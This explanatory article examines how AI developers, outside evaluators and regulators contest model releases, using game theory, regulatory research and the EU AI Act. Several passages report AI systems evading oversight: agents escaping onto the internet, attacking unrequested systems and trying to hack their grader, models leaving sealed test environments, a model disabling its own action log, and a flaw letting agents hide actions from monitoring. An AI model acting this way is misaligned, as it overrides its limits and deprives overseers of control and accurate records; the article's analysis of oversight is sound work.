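# Stable adversarial relationships between AI developers and external evaluators or regulators

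## What a lasting adversarial relationship with an AI developer is

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, let outside evaluators test those models for dangers. The evaluators check whether a model can help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it does things its developer never intended. They work for non-profit research groups, auditing firms and governments. At every release, the developer wants to ship on time, keep its methods secret and protect its reputation, while the evaluators want more time, more access and the freedom to publish. The same conflict returns within months, when the developer has a new model to release.

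A *bounded adversarial relationship* is a lasting relationship in which two parties with opposed interests contest decisions within limits that both keep to. Prosecutors and defence lawyers, for example, oppose each other in court, follow the same court's rulings and face each other again in later cases. The parties need not dislike each other. People at a developer and people at an evaluator may share the same worries about AI, and may once have worked together. Their interests are opposed because of their positions, since an extra month of testing loses the developer sales but has very little effect on the evaluator.

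### One release dispute, four ways

A hypothetical case shows how this relationship differs from similar ones. A developer called Larch plans to release a model on 1 June. On 20 May, an *external evaluator* (an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices) finds that the model sometimes switches off the log of its own actions. The evaluator wants four more weeks of testing. Larch replies that the fault is rare and that customers are waiting.

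If the two are partners, they share the relevant aim. Larch's engineers did not know about the fault and do not want to ship it. Both teams look for the cause and agree to move the release date, so neither needs a right against the other.

*Capture* is the process by which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. If the evaluator is captured, it drops its request, perhaps because Larch provides most of its income or because its staff hope to work there one day. It describes the fault as minor in its report, and Larch ships the model on 1 June. To an onlooker, the friendly meetings and the rest of the relationship can look a lot like partnership.

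In open conflict, each side tries to remove the other. Larch cancels the evaluator's access and threatens to sue over confidentiality, while the evaluator leaks the finding and campaigns to have Larch shut down. They do not work together on the next model.

In the bounded version, Larch and the evaluator keep disagreeing. A contract from the year before gives the evaluator ten extra days when it finds a fault of this kind, and the right to publish its opinion. Larch makes the final decision on the release date and may remove trade secrets from what the evaluator publishes. The evaluator uses its ten days, Larch releases the model on 11 June over its objection, and the evaluator publishes a report that calls the release premature. In October they repeat the process with the next model.

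Larch ships a faulty model in both the captured and the bounded version, so an onlooker cannot tell from the release alone which one he is watching. A public record of disagreement helps, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator, has left one. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on non-public material that Anthropic supplied, and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both the original review and an updated version, which covered changes it expected Anthropic to make.

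Anthropic and METR continued to deal with each other after the quarrel. In September, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of a later model, Claude Opus 5.5. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR did that work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An editing stage like this does little harm while the evaluator can refuse the edits, but capture could begin there without anyone outside noticing.

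### The parties and what they can do to each other

The developer starts with most of the power. It owns the model, the computers and the records, and it employs the people who trained it. It can choose the evaluator, narrow the questions and shorten the visit. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

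The developer's own staff, whom evaluators depend on for explanations, can also come under pressure. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with third-party evaluators (CNBC, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, and the public facts do not settle it. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would hamper an evaluator whether or not he is right about why he was dismissed.

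Non-profit evaluators want access to developers' models, and they want their findings to change what developers do. METR is the best known, though it has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its funding has grown fast. CNBC put its contributions at $13.6 million for all of 2024, compared with commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Redwood Research and Transluce do related safety work, and SecureBio reviews biological risks. These groups put pressure on developers mainly by publishing their findings. They can also find faults that a developer has missed, which gives the developer a reason to invite them back.

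In a pilot between 21 July and 11 August 2026, outside evaluators got OpenAI to change its system, but OpenAI largely decided how much anyone else would learn about it. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* described one flaw they found, which agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary over which OpenAI held a *redaction right*, the right to have specified confidential information removed.

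Commercial auditors have larger staffs, and they want fees and usually further business. Anthropic has hired Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic itself pays for the work. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026. A commercial auditor can refuse to vouch for a developer, but it may then lose that developer as a client.

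Government testers want to know how a model could harm national security, and they want developers to keep bringing models to them. The Biden administration created the American testing body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* listed its duties in 2025 as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations, serving as industry's main point of contact in the government, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The last is an odd duty for a body that tests the same companies' products. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security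 Institute, also has a voluntary agreement with OpenAI.

Much of this work is partnership. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American centre found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI wanted to learn of such holes before criminals found them. The same two parties could still clash over a release date, so "adversarial" describes the matter in dispute more than the two parties. The American centre's influence also depends on who listens to it. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

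Regulators and law officers with legal powers, by contrast, can act without an invitation from the developer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that he cited 80 incidents as signs of a loss of control. The developer can respond in court or lobby for a different law, but it cannot end the case by cancelling a contract.

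### Core decisions and procedural concessions

A *core decision* is about whether, when and to whom a developer releases a model, how it trains the model, or how much risk is acceptable. A *procedural concession* changes how people prepare or check a decision, through access, notice, testing time or reporting, but not who makes it. Larch conceded ten days and a right of publication but kept the release date. Anthropic's arrangement with METR follows the same pattern. Reuters described METR getting company hardware, office space and internal access, with no company veto over its findings, but did not mention METR having any say over releases.

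The line between the two can shift, and delay shifts it most easily. Suppose Larch will sell its model for four months before replacing it. A five-day testing window uses up about 4 per cent of that period, and a ninety-day window uses up three quarters. If a rival launches during the longer window, Larch will also lose many of its customers. The evaluator hasn't refused anything, and Larch still formally decides whether to release the model, but whoever controls the length of the window has more or less made that decision.

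An evaluator may also have too little time to find firm grounds for an objection. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and OpenAI asked outside researchers to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the researchers had two days on site at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

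Other procedures change in the same way. An evaluator may need an *attestation*, a developer's formal confirmation of a fact, before it can publish what an employee told it. If the developer withholds confirmation of the one fact that matters, a rule about evidence ends up restricting what the evaluator can conclude. Notifying a government can likewise turn into *de facto licensing* if developers wait for official approval before release, even though no law requires it. Developers therefore have reason to bargain hard over arrangements that look like paperwork, and evaluators have the same reason to care about them.

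### How outside checking became a public issue in autumn 2026

Few people outside the field had heard of these organisations until the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped onto the open internet, attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into outside organisations' real systems. In both cases the developer's precautions had failed, which made its assurances about the next model less credible.

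On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower growth in what AI models can do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators within each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination among governments worldwide. Anthropic committed itself unilaterally to the first step. It promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to *embedded evaluators*, external evaluators whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems, records and employees. They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. This somewhat overstates the evaluators' authority, because bank supervisors have legal powers, while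 the evaluators would rely on an agreement with the company.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said that OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection has force even if Amodei is sincere, because a company that volunteers for inspection also gets to write the terms of that inspection.

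President Trump then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method.

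The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it cannot be legally enforced, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quoted a line that leaves room for writing the four steps into law later. Signatories and officials disagreed on how much they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

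Public promises give critics a standard to judge developers by. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models. Mother Jones objected that the assessors would have limited access and that OpenAI would often approve the members of their teams. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but found that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge, and noted that OpenAI cited the accord but not the pledge.

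Neither the pledges nor the accord gave evaluators *blocking power*, the ability, in law or in practice, to stop, delay or withdraw a model's release against the developer's will. Most evaluators lack this power, so METR can publicly call Anthropic's argument weak and Anthropic can still release the model. A damaging report may persuade a developer to wait, but the decision is still the developer's. The bounded relationship therefore exists only in part. Some evaluators return for one model after another and disagree in public under written limits, but they contest the evidence for a release far more than the release itself, and their access depends largely on the developer's consent.

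Amodei himself had asked for more than this. In June, The Decoder reported, he called for a system like aircraft inspection, with compulsory third-party tests and a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) returned to the subject in November with an early outline of legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

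## Why conflict can settle instead of escalating

Larch's evaluator lost the argument over the June release, published its objection and came back in October. Both sides stayed within their limits, although each could have gained something by breaking them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two explanations. The first is that the parties settle into a steady rate of cheating and checking, where neither would gain by changing only its own behavior. The second is that they behave better than that because they expect to deal with each other again.

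### A single inspection

Suppose Larch knows about a fault before release. It can disclose the fault or conceal it, and an inspector can check the model or not. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. If Larch conceals the fault and nobody checks, it gains *g*, perhaps the sales from an earlier launch. If the inspector checks, they always find the fault, and Larch loses *F* through fines, delay and bad press. The inspector spends effort *c* on a check and gains *b* from a catch, perhaps as reputation or new funding. Game theorists call this the inspection game.

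| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Larch conceals** | Larch loses *F*; inspector gets *b* − *c* | Larch gains *g*; inspector gets 0 |
| **Larch discloses** | Larch gets 0; inspector loses *c* | Both get 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector never checks, Larch conceals. Checking is then worthwhile as long as *b* is larger than *c*, so the inspector starts to check. Larch responds by disclosing, the inspector finds nothing and stops checking, and Larch conceals again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

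Let *p* be the probability of a check. Concealment earns Larch (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* on average, while disclosure earns it nothing. The two are equal when *p* = *g*/(*g* + *F*). Let *q* be the probability that Larch conceals. A check earns the inspector *qb* − *c* on average, and staying away earns nothing, so the two are equal when *q* = *c*/*b*. At these values, each side's probability depends only on the other side's gains and losses.

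If *g* = 20, *F* = 180, *c* = 1 and *b* = 20, the inspector checks 10 per cent of the time (20/200) and Larch conceals the fault 5 per cent of the time (1/20). In a thousand releases with a fault of this kind, Larch would conceal fifty faults and the inspector would catch five of them.

Suppose a new law raises Larch's loss to 380. A 5 per cent chance of a check then cancels out Larch's gain from concealment, and the inspector, who pays for every check, cuts back to that rate. Larch still conceals 5 per cent of the time. The inspector now catches two or three of the fifty concealed faults instead of five, so the heavier penalty leaves slightly more of them undiscovered.

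In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) argues that heavier penalties don't reduce crime, because the police can relax when the penalty goes up. People who expect a heavier penalty to work tend to treat the chance of getting caught as fixed. Tsebelis had already named this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", since it treats the criminal as if he were alone on an island with the weather.

On Tsebelis's reading, concealment falls only when the cost of a check falls or the value of a catch rises. AI evaluators bargain over terms that affect both. If employee-like access halves the cost of a check to 0.5, Larch's rate of concealment falls to 2.5 per cent. If a redaction right keeps the best findings out of public view and halves the value of a catch to 10, the rate doubles to 10 per cent. However, *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) drew the opposite conclusion about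 the inspector's reward from the same family of games.

*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. For example, a larger fine may well make a bigger headline, which makes the catch more valuable. If *b* doubles to 40 when *F* rises to 380, concealment falls to 2.5 per cent after all.

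The order of moves also matters. In Tsebelis's model both sides choose at once, but an inspector may be able to announce a rate of checks in advance and stick to it. If that rate is above 10 per cent, Larch does better to disclose every time. With the heavier penalty, any rate above 5 per cent is enough, so half as many checks achieve the same deterrence. But the inspector then pays for checks that never find anything, and will be tempted to skip them. Only a contract or a law can hold the inspector to the schedule, which is one reason to put testing periods in writing even when both sides are on good terms.

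Adding another player changes the result again. Spengler (2012) restated Tsebelis's finding and then modelled bribery, with an inspector watching both the briber and the official who may return the favour. In this model, heavier penalties on the official led to fewer completed deals, but heavier penalties on the briber led to more, because officials became more willing to return the favour. If auditing works like bribery, punishing an auditor who sells a favourable opinion would do more good than punishing the developer who buys it. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to consider who bears a penalty as well as how large it is.

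### When the same parties meet again

Some concealment is the best outcome anyone can hope for in a single inspection. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) asked what changes when a company and a regulator expect to deal with each other for years. He built on political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on how selfish players come to cooperate.

Scholz looked into two pollution cases in California. In one district, a company and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have. For illustration, he put the cut at 100 tons a year and the company's cost at $2 million. In another district, a company fought a similar rule in court, then installed the smallest device the law allowed and ran it badly. That cut emissions by 75 tons at best and probably cost more than $3 million.

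Cooperation was better for both sides, but each risked being cheated by the other. Scholz imagined a company that misled a lenient agency, spent only $1 million and cut only 50 tons. He also imagined an agency that accepted the company's improvements and then demanded the legally required equipment as well, which would cut 125 tons and cost the company $4 million. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. In the first district, the company sent the agency formal letters about its progress, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by telephone.

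*Tit-for-tat* is a simple way out of the dilemma. A player using it cooperates at first, then copies the other player's last move. A tit-for-tat evaluator would go easy on a developer that had been open about its last model and be strict with one that had not. Whether this keeps a developer honest depends on how much the developer cares about the next round. Scholz measured this with a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1, which rises with how much the developer values later gains relative to present ones and how likely it thinks another round is.

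The usual textbook payoffs show how large *w* has to be. Larch earns *T* = 5 when it conceals a fault from a trusting evaluator, *R* = 3 when it is open and the evaluator trusts it, *P* = 1 when it conceals and the evaluator is strict, and *S* = 0 when it is open and the evaluator is strict. If Larch is always open, it earns 3 per release, for a total of 3/(1 − *w*). If it always conceals, it earns 5 once and 1 per release after that, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Openness does at least as well as concealment when *w* is 1/2 or more.

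Larch could instead conceal a fault, behave well during the strict release that follows to win back the evaluator's trust, and then conceal again. It would earn 5 and 0 alternately, worth 5/(1 − *w*²) in total. Openness is worth at least as much only when *w* is 2/3 or more, so tit-for-tat needs a weight at least that high. In general, the threshold is the larger of (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *P*). It was 0.5 for the company in Scholz's pollution example. He estimated that an average industrial company of the time, which paid about 20 per cent a year for its capital, would have a weight of 0.8.

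A weight of 1/2 would be enough if the evaluator never trusted Larch again after a single lapse. Game theorists call this strategy a *grim trigger*. The lower weight suffices because Larch could not win back trust after a lapse. However, a single false alarm would also end cooperation permanently, and a blacklisted developer has no reason to improve.

An inspector's power to block releases raises *w* if that power lasts. Suppose Larch values what happens at its next release at 0.8 of what happens now. If it is certain to face the same inspector then, *w* is 0.8 and tit-for-tat works. If the inspector comes by invitation, and there is a 30 per cent chance that Larch will not renew the invitation, *w* falls to 0.56 and Larch does better by cheating. If the inspector has a legal power to stop the next release, Larch cannot avoid the inspector by withholding an invitation. A power that may lapse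 before the next release raises *w* much less, even if it worries Larch today.

Delaying a release can also lower the threshold by reducing *S*, the payoff Larch receives while it is behaving well but the inspector has not yet relaxed. If the delay reduces *S* from 0 to −1, the craftier plan becomes less attractive and the threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/2. But if *S* falls to −2, a developer that has already lapsed prefers permanent hostilities to making amends unless its weight is at least 0.6. The inspector therefore has to keep the penalty large enough to deter a lapse but small enough that making amends is still worthwhile.

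A race between developers, however, makes honesty harder to sustain. Scholz expected companies close to bankruptcy to cheat because they care little about later rewards, and he cited research in which companies falling behind their peers were the most likely to break the law. A developer that thinks the next few months will decide the whole market has a similar reason to cheat, even if it is rich. The race also increases *T*, the immediate gain from concealment. If *T* rises from 5 to 6, the threshold reaches 1, and no developer that discounts the future at all will stay honest under tit-for-tat.

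Politics can also shorten the time a developer expects to deal with the same regulator. If Larch expects the next government to abolish the inspectorate, it has less reason to earn the inspectorate's goodwill. Scholz showed that cooperation stops being worthwhile at some point before such a change, so a regulator may lose influence while it still has all its legal powers. Developers can't take the American testing body's future for granted either, since it changed its name twice in about three years.

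Poor evidence also makes cooperation harder to sustain. Scholz treated uncertainty as if it made each round longer, because the inspector needs more time to learn what the company did. If a round lasts two years instead of one, a yearly weight of 0.8 becomes 0.64, just under the 2/3 that tit-for-tat needs with the textbook numbers. Evaluators who get only a few days on site, as the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in did, may not learn what a developer hid until several models later. They may also accuse it wrongly. If both sides play tit-for-tat, one mistaken punishment provokes retaliation, which can continue back and forth even though nobody cheated in the first place.

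Scholz also found that the overall size of a penalty had no effect on his threshold, which partly agrees with Tsebelis. The threshold depended on how much less a well-behaved company suffered than a badly behaved one. In a worked example on workplace safety, the threshold started at 0.67. Lighter penalties for companies that complied, together with the lighter penalties that came with lenient inspection, brought it down to 0.24. Letting cooperative companies meet the same goals by methods that were 10 per cent cheaper brought it down to 0.23.

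In the same example, better monitoring of companies that were already cooperating raised the threshold to 0.92, because freedom from close supervision was part of their reward. This is a problem for voluntary embedding, since a developer that admits evaluators to its offices takes on a burden that a more secretive rival avoids. Unless the evaluators give it something in return, such as a faster review, other developers have little reason to do the same.

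A regulator can also take advantage of good behaviour. Scholz described an agency with a fixed budget that saves effort on cooperative factories and then uses the savings to inspect every factory more closely, so those that complied to avoid strict inspection face it anyway. The factories could resist together, but no single factory can, because the agency would use its whole reserve against it. Developers who treat each small concession as the start of a larger demand are worrying about something like this. They would find it easier to resist together than Scholz's factories would, since only a few companies build the most capable models.

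All of this assumes a next round in which misconduct in the last one can be punished. The assumption is reasonable for most faults in AI models, since developers release new models every few months. It fails for a fault that causes a catastrophe, because no later strictness could make up for the harm. The repeated game therefore supports trust between evaluator and developer much better on ordinary matters than on the gravest ones, where protection has to come from a check before release.

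### The enforcement pyramid

Scholz's regulator could only be lenient or strict. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gave the regulator a range of responses, arranged as an *enforcement pyramid*. The regulator often uses the cheap, gentle measures at the wide base and rarely uses the harsher ones towards the narrow top. It starts at the bottom, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when the company improves. For Larch, the steps might be a private request to fix the fault, a formal warning, a published finding, a delay to the release and finally a ban. The book added a second pyramid for an entire industry, from self-regulation at the base to direct government control further up.

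Ayres and Braithwaite reached tit-for-tat by a different route from Scholz, who assumed that companies care only about cost. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in coal mining, the drug industry and nursing homes, and he found mixed motives, sometimes in the same person. Some managers obeyed the law only when it was profitable. Others agreed to expensive changes even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, explaining that the law required it or that it was better for the residents. Managers will cheat a regulator that relies on persuasion alone when they see an advantage in it, but a regulator that relies on punishment insults the conscientious ones, who then stop volunteering anything. An AI evaluator who treats all of a developer's staff as suspects could likewise lose its best sources.

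The fieldwork also suggests that publication may work as a sanction, which matters because most AI evaluators have few others. Executives whose companies had gone through public scandals cared deeply about their reputations, even though serious financial damage was not widespread. A critical report may therefore hurt a developer more than its effect on sales would suggest, though probably less when the company can blame a rival's worse behaviour.

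*Responsive Regulation* claims that the more severe a regulator's harshest measures are, the less often it will need them. A company that knows the regulator can shut it down will settle while the regulator is still making private requests. This depends on the company believing that the regulator would escalate. A ban on a popular model angers customers and invites lawsuits, so a regulator with no other tool may never use it, and the developer will know that. Steps between private requests and a ban make the threat believable. AI oversight in 2026 had few such steps. Evaluators could criticise, and the American government could escalate as far as the June ban on Claude Fable 5, but no one had a settled procedure for, say, a thirty-day delay.

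Braithwaite (2005) conceded in *Responsive regulation and developing economies* that powerful sanctions also cost money and require a capable state. He was writing about poor countries, but a small non-profit facing a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has much the same problem. In *Responsive regulation*, his summary of the theory, he describes an answer he calls networked escalation, in which a regulator too weak to escalate alone brings in others who can apply pressure with it. An AI evaluator might likewise take a dispute to journalists, insurers or a government, if its contract lets it tell them what it found.

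### Who watches the regulator

The conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate also help them collude: they meet often, know each other well and use discretion to settle matters. In Scholz's pollution example, the agency gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the company does. If leniency earned it political support that it valued as much as 26 tons, it would be lenient every time. The company could then cheat every time, and this regulatory capture would be stable because neither side would have a reason to change.

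Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for regulatory capture is *tripartism*, giving citizens' groups a real part in regulation alongside the agency and the company. To watch both sides of an AI dispute, such a group would need to see the inspector's evidence, attend the inspector's negotiations with the developer, and have some way to act if the inspector gave way. A company would then have to win over two bodies with different interests and sources of support. Ayres and Braithwaite distinguished three forms of capture and argued that tripartism could allow a beneficial kind while preventing corruption.

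The third party may have interests of its own. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite did not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, and that their proposals were therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. In AI, a watchdog might depend on donors with a stake in a rival company, or might raise more money from a scandal than from a problem that is fixed quietly. These risks are better reasons to have more than one watchdog and make them disclose their funding than to leave the inspector and the developer without a third party.

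### Tests on workplace safety and competition law

Scholz (1991), in *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness*, tested the theory on American workplaces by comparing enforcement by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) across states and relating it to injury rates. Enforcement reduced injuries more where it was cooperative. This is real support for the theory because injuries matter in themselves. But states differ in many ways besides how their inspectors behave, so the comparison cannot establish whether cooperation caused the larger reduction.

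The study also found a problem for tripartism. The groups that stood to benefit from safer workplaces opposed the cooperative strategy and sabotaged it. Scholz attributed this to the difficulty of controlling inspectors. Outsiders can count fines and inspections, but they can't easily tell whether an inspector is lenient for strategic reasons or has been corrupted. They press for strictness because they can check it, even when it protects workers less well. Critics of the agreements between AI companies and evaluators face the same difficulty, so evaluators who want to stay on friendly terms with a developer have another reason to publish their disagreements.

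Cooperation may also reduce injuries in ways that have little to do with rewards and threats. *Can government facilitate cooperation*, a later article on OSHA, describes two models. In the first, only inspections that end in a penalty should make a workplace safer. In the second, an inspection prompted by a worker's complaint can help even without a penalty, because managers learn from it that their workers do not trust them. If the second model is right, an evaluator does some good just by telling a developer what it did not know, and blocking power matters less for that part of the work.

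Nielsen and Parker examined tit-for-tat more directly in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009), using businesses' dealings with Australia's competition regulator. They asked companies how the regulator had reacted to them during an investigation, and how it had responded to their own reactions. They then measured two versions of the theory, tit-for-tat and a *restorative* style that relies on dialogue and repairing harm.

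The study found little sign of tit-for-tat. Where it did happen, a little evidence linked it to better behaviour, but none linked it to better attitudes. There was clearer evidence that the restorative style affected attitudes, but none that it affected behaviour. The results rest on companies' own perceptions, and a company under investigation may not notice that the regulator is responding to it. But tit-for-tat cannot work as Scholz intended if companies do not notice it, because its strength lies in being easy to recognise. An AI evaluator that means to reward openness should say so beforehand and make the reward visible.

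People had long argued in public about the same regulator's style. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen describe how its former chairman, Allan Fels, used the media aggressively against companies that broke the law. Opinion about him was sharply divided, and they argue that both camps relied on one-sided theories, one of conflict and deterrence and the other of cooperation and voluntary compliance. People who judge METR or OpenAI by how friendly or hostile they sound make the same mistake.

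The evidence for the pyramid is therefore weaker than its reputation suggests. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls it arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement, and Braithwaite lists later studies as evidence that it works. But the OSHA comparison concerns a cooperative style in general, and the Australian study found few cases of the full sequence of lapse, punishment and forgiveness. None of this work examined a product that its own maker does not fully understand.

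### Models of AI companies and private regulators

A few researchers have built formal models of AI oversight. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a *regulatory market*, in which a government sets safety targets and AI companies hire private regulators to show that they meet the targets. In its evolutionary model, companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies have been doing well.

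Bova and his colleagues warned against paying regulators only for catching unsafe conduct. Companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard regulators are looking, which leaves regulators with little to catch and little reason to invent better tests. This resembles the cycle in the inspection game, and it is a reason not to make bounties the main source of income for evaluators. Bova and his colleagues recommended paying regulators by default and withholding the money when one misses unsafe conduct it should have found.

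That scheme needs a government that pays and a way to find out afterwards what a regulator missed. The second condition is harder to meet, because a missed fault may be discovered through an accident or another evaluator's tests, or never. The assumption that players copy successful players also suits an industry with many companies and regulators better than one where a few developers deal with a few evaluators they know personally.

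## Who has the power to block a release

An inspector who can legally block the next release has more leverage over a developer than one who comes only by invitation, provided the power still exists when that release is due. By December 2026, the European Union had this legal power but had not used it. The US government had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market in June, though Congress had passed no law on the release of AI models. China required companies to register many AI services before opening them to the public.

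### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of control. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office handles most of the enforcement. The Commission's website on the Act gives the text of each power. *Article 91* covers requests for information, *Article 92* evaluations, *Article 93* restrictions and *Article 101* fines.

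| Step | When the Commission can take it | What it means for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to judge whether the developer is complying | Must answer by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | Must give access to the model |
| Mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | Must reduce the risk |
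| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Must limit or end the model's availability in the EU |
| Fine (Article 101) | The developer broke the Act or failed to comply with a step above, intentionally or through negligence | Pays up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office prefers to start with technical talks and use these powers if the talks fall short. If a developer offers during the talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This approach resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

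Read literally, Article 93 requires more evidence for a milder measure. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask a developer to mitigate a systemic risk, but it can ask for a model to be withdrawn whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". In practice it would probably want an evaluation before doing either, because EU courts expect a harsh measure to be proportionate to the problem.

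The Commission only "requests" a withdrawal, and the penalty for refusing is a fine, which a rich developer could choose to pay while it keeps selling. Suppose Larch has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, which caps the fine at €300 million. If its new model earns €100 million a month in Europe, selling it for four months after the request would bring in €400 million. Larch would gain by refusing, unless the Commission could fine it again or European customers stopped buying from a company openly defying the law.

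A stronger power took effect on 10 August. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, lets the European Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, which can include keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find *prima facie*, meaning on first examination, that the developer has broken the Act. The regulation sets no time limit on an interim order and names no separate penalty for ignoring one.

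The danger of a model is therefore not enough to justify an interim order. Suppose Larch found that its model switches off its own log, and then assessed the risk and took precautions. The Commission would have to argue that those precautions fell short of what the Act requires.

A developer that received an interim order might also challenge the Commission's power to issue it. The regulation rests on Articles 92 and 101, which allow the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fining procedures, whereas Article 93 allows it only to make requests. Larch's lawyers could argue that the Commission had turned a power to request into a power to order without the legislature's approval. The Commission could reply that a fining procedure is of little use if the harm happens before it ends. The courts are unlikely to settle the question until the Commission issues such an order.

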